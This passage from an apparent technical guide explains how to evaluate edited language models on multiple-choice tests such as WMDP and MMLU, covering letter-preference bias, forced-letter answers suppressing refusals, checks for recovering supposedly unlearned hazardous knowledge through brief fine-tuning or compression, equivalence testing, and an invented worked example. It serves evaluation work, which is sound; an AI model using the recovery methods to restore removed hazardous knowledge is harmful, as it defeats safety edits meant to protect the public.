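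The comparison is less precise than the percentages suggest, because the reference model got only 18 of the 100 questions wrong in the original order and its 6% is a single question. If its true rate were 25%, it would still recover one question or none about 4% of the time. On the other benchmark, MMBench, the rates were 9% and 7%. The 234 models in the main study showed no sign of hidden knowledge. The result shows that unlearning can leave answers recoverable in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

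### What letter tests miss about behaviour

A model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) reported that two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen, almost never refused WMDP questions when they had to answer with a letter. When they answered in their own words, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. Letter accuracy did not predict refusal, since it was roughly the same on questions a model often refused and on those it never refused. The researchers also found evidence inside Llama that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but they could not confirm this in Qwen.

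A letter test can therefore miss the whole effect of an edit that changes refusals. Training a model to refuse hazardous questions, or removing its refusals, might leave its WMDP score unchanged. A low WMDP score after unlearning also doesn't show that the model would decline a dangerous request. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing letter tests with open-ended ones.

The lack of refusals helps when measuring knowledge, because refusals distort the score. But if a test offers "I don't know" as an option, a model may shift toward that option's letter because of what the option says, as the NPO model did.

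### Checks from cheap to costly

Most of the early checks reuse answers that the developer already has:

1. Check the scoring by grading the same answers against deliberately wrong letters. With one lenient rule, Khan and colleagues found that a model scored 87% against the right letters and 84% against wrong ones, so the rule measured almost nothing.
2. Count the letters and compute accuracy by key letter for the original and edited models. If the letter probabilities are available, look at the second choices too.
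3. Ask the questions in all cyclic orderings and correct for the letter preference. With four options, this takes four times as many prompts.
4. Score the answer texts without letters, and repeat the test with the question hidden. Also include some prompts that state the answer, to see whether the model can use information at all.
5. Let the model write its own answers, and read them. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
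6. Try to bring the knowledge back by compressing the model or training it briefly on unrelated material, and give a control model the same treatment.
7. Compare the edited model with a reference model. This is cheap if a suitable one exists, but training one from scratch may cost more than all the other checks together.

The number of checks needed depends on the aim of the edit. After unlearning, a developer should work through the whole list, but can stop as soon as one check finds substantial knowledge, because that disproves the claim of removal. After a behavioural edit, a text score at the original level shows that the model kept the knowledge, so the recovery tests are unnecessary. The developer still needs the open-ended test to see whether the edit changed the behaviour.

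Quick checks can miss knowledge that brief further training reveals. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a reasoning model that did worse at mathematics after later training. The researchers registered in advance that they would call the ability lost if neither of two quick interventions recovered at least half of the extra loss. The best result was 43%, but 20 training updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics, closed at least 97% of the gap.

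Recovery can be just as quick after unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%, after training on five examples from outside the forgotten material. Five such examples could hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that give the model as little new information as possible, so that any recovery is unlikely to come from new learning.

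Compression is worth trying because many users will compress the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the weights are compressed to 4 bits. But Fan and colleagues' NPO model did not recover on WMDP under compression, so a failure to recover proves little.

### Reading the results together

No single measurement separates all the explanations, but combinations of them narrow the choice:

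| Pattern of results | Explanation it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shares shift, but accuracy on a balanced test holds | A new habit when guessing | A small loss that gains elsewhere offset |
| One letter dominates and accuracy falls, but correcting for the preference restores it | Selection failure | Partial loss, or reliance on clues in the options |
| The correction does not help, but text scores hold | A broken link between options and letters | Loss of knowledge that the text test does not cover |
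| Letter and text scores both fall, and the model fails even when the prompt states the answer | A general fault in answering | Whether the knowledge survives |
| Letter and text scores both fall, but the model succeeds when the prompt states the answer | Knowledge loss or blocked recall | Which of the two it is |
| Brief unrelated training restores the scores of the edited model but not those of a reference model | Surviving knowledge | How easily a user could reach it |
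| Brief training helps the edited model no more than the reference model | Knowledge loss | Recovery by routes that nobody tested |
| Accuracy is below chance in every ordering, but not when the question is hidden | Avoidance | False beliefs, or refusals counted as wrong answers |
| Letter scores hold, but the model refuses more often in its own words | A change in behaviour | Changes too small for the letter test to detect |

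Several patterns can apply to one model, so it is best to read the table separately for the targeted subject and for everything else.

### Testing for "no damage"

A developer may find no statistically significant difference between two models because the test was too short. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result is not evidence that the models are the same. An equivalence test checks whether any difference is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the limits for a negligible difference in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest.

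The usual procedure is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 3 points, for example, one test must rule out a loss of 3 points or more and the other a gain of 3 points or more. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to lie between −3 and +3. If a model's answers vary from run to run, one can first average the results for each question over several runs, as *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) does over five.

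Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this test to comparisons of original and compressed models. The number of questions required depends on d, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and on the margin m:

n = ( (1.645 + z) · √d / m )²

Singh sets z to 0.84, intending an undamaged model to pass 80% of the time. But both one-sided tests have to succeed, and each would fail in 20% of cases, so the model would pass only about 60% of the time. Setting z to 1.28 gives the intended 80% and requires about 39% more questions. On MMLU, the median value of d in Singh's data was 14%:

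| Margin | Questions with z = 0.84 | Questions with z = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 962 | 1,333 |
| ±2 points | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| ±1 point | 8,656 | 11,990 |

These figures are for a true difference of zero, and any real difference raises them. At the same d, WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions would not quite be enough for a margin of 3 points.

A model's answers can change a lot without changing its score. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression had done no noticeable harm, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

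### One invented edit, judged twice

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model to flatter its users less. The developer tests it before and after on 1,000 four-option questions, with 250 keyed to each letter, and sets a margin of 3 points:

| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on A/B/C/D | 26/25/25/24% | 68.5/11/10.5/10% |
| Accuracy on questions keyed A/B/C/D | 72/70/70/68% | 94/36/34/32% |
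| Accuracy | 70% | 49% |
| Accuracy corrected for letter preference | 71% | 67% |
| The same with the question hidden | 31% | 31% |
| Text score without listed options | 58% | 57% |

Accuracy fell by 21 points after the edit. Correcting for guessing would put the share of known answers at 60% before the edit and 32% afterwards, suggesting that the model lost almost half its knowledge. But the edited model answers "A" to more than two-thirds of the questions. Its accuracy rose on questions where A was correct and fell by more than 30 points on the others. Knowledge loss combined with a habit of guessing "A" could still produce these figures.

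Correcting for the letter preference raises the edited model's accuracy from 49% to 67%. Clues in the options alone cannot explain a score that high, because the model reaches only 31% when the question is hidden. In the table of patterns, this result points to selection failure, though the model may also have lost some of the knowledge.

The text scores help to estimate how large that loss could be. Suppose 60 text answers changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. The change is −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −2.7 to +0.7, so the edited model passes at the chosen margin. It would have failed at a margin of 2 points. For the corrected letter scores, suppose 90 answers became wrong and 50 became right. The change is −4.0 points, with an interval from −5.9 to −2.1, so the model fails on this measure. It may fail because the letter preference varies between questions, so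 one fixed correction does not remove all of it, or because the edit removed a little knowledge and the text test missed the loss.

The developer can report that knowledge, as measured by text, stayed within 3 points and that the edit damaged letter selection. Reporting a 21-point loss of knowledge would be wrong. These figures don't show whether the model flatters its users less. Finding that out requires an open-ended test.

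Suppose the same figures came from an edit meant to remove hazardous knowledge, with all 1,000 questions on the hazardous subject. The corrected accuracy and the text score would show that the model still has nearly all the knowledge, so the edit would have failed, even though the fall from 70% to 49% looks like partial success. The developer would need no further checks.

If the text score had instead fallen to 26%, and the corrected accuracy to about the same level, the developer of the behavioural edit would have good reason to suspect serious damage. The developer of the unlearning edit could not yet conclude that the knowledge was gone. With 1,000 questions, the upper 95% limit on a score of 26% is about 28.3%, so under the know-or-guess model, the edited model could still know about 44 of the answers. It could also know many more that it is blocked from recalling. The developer would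 next test it with prompts that state the answer, then briefly train it further alongside a reference model.
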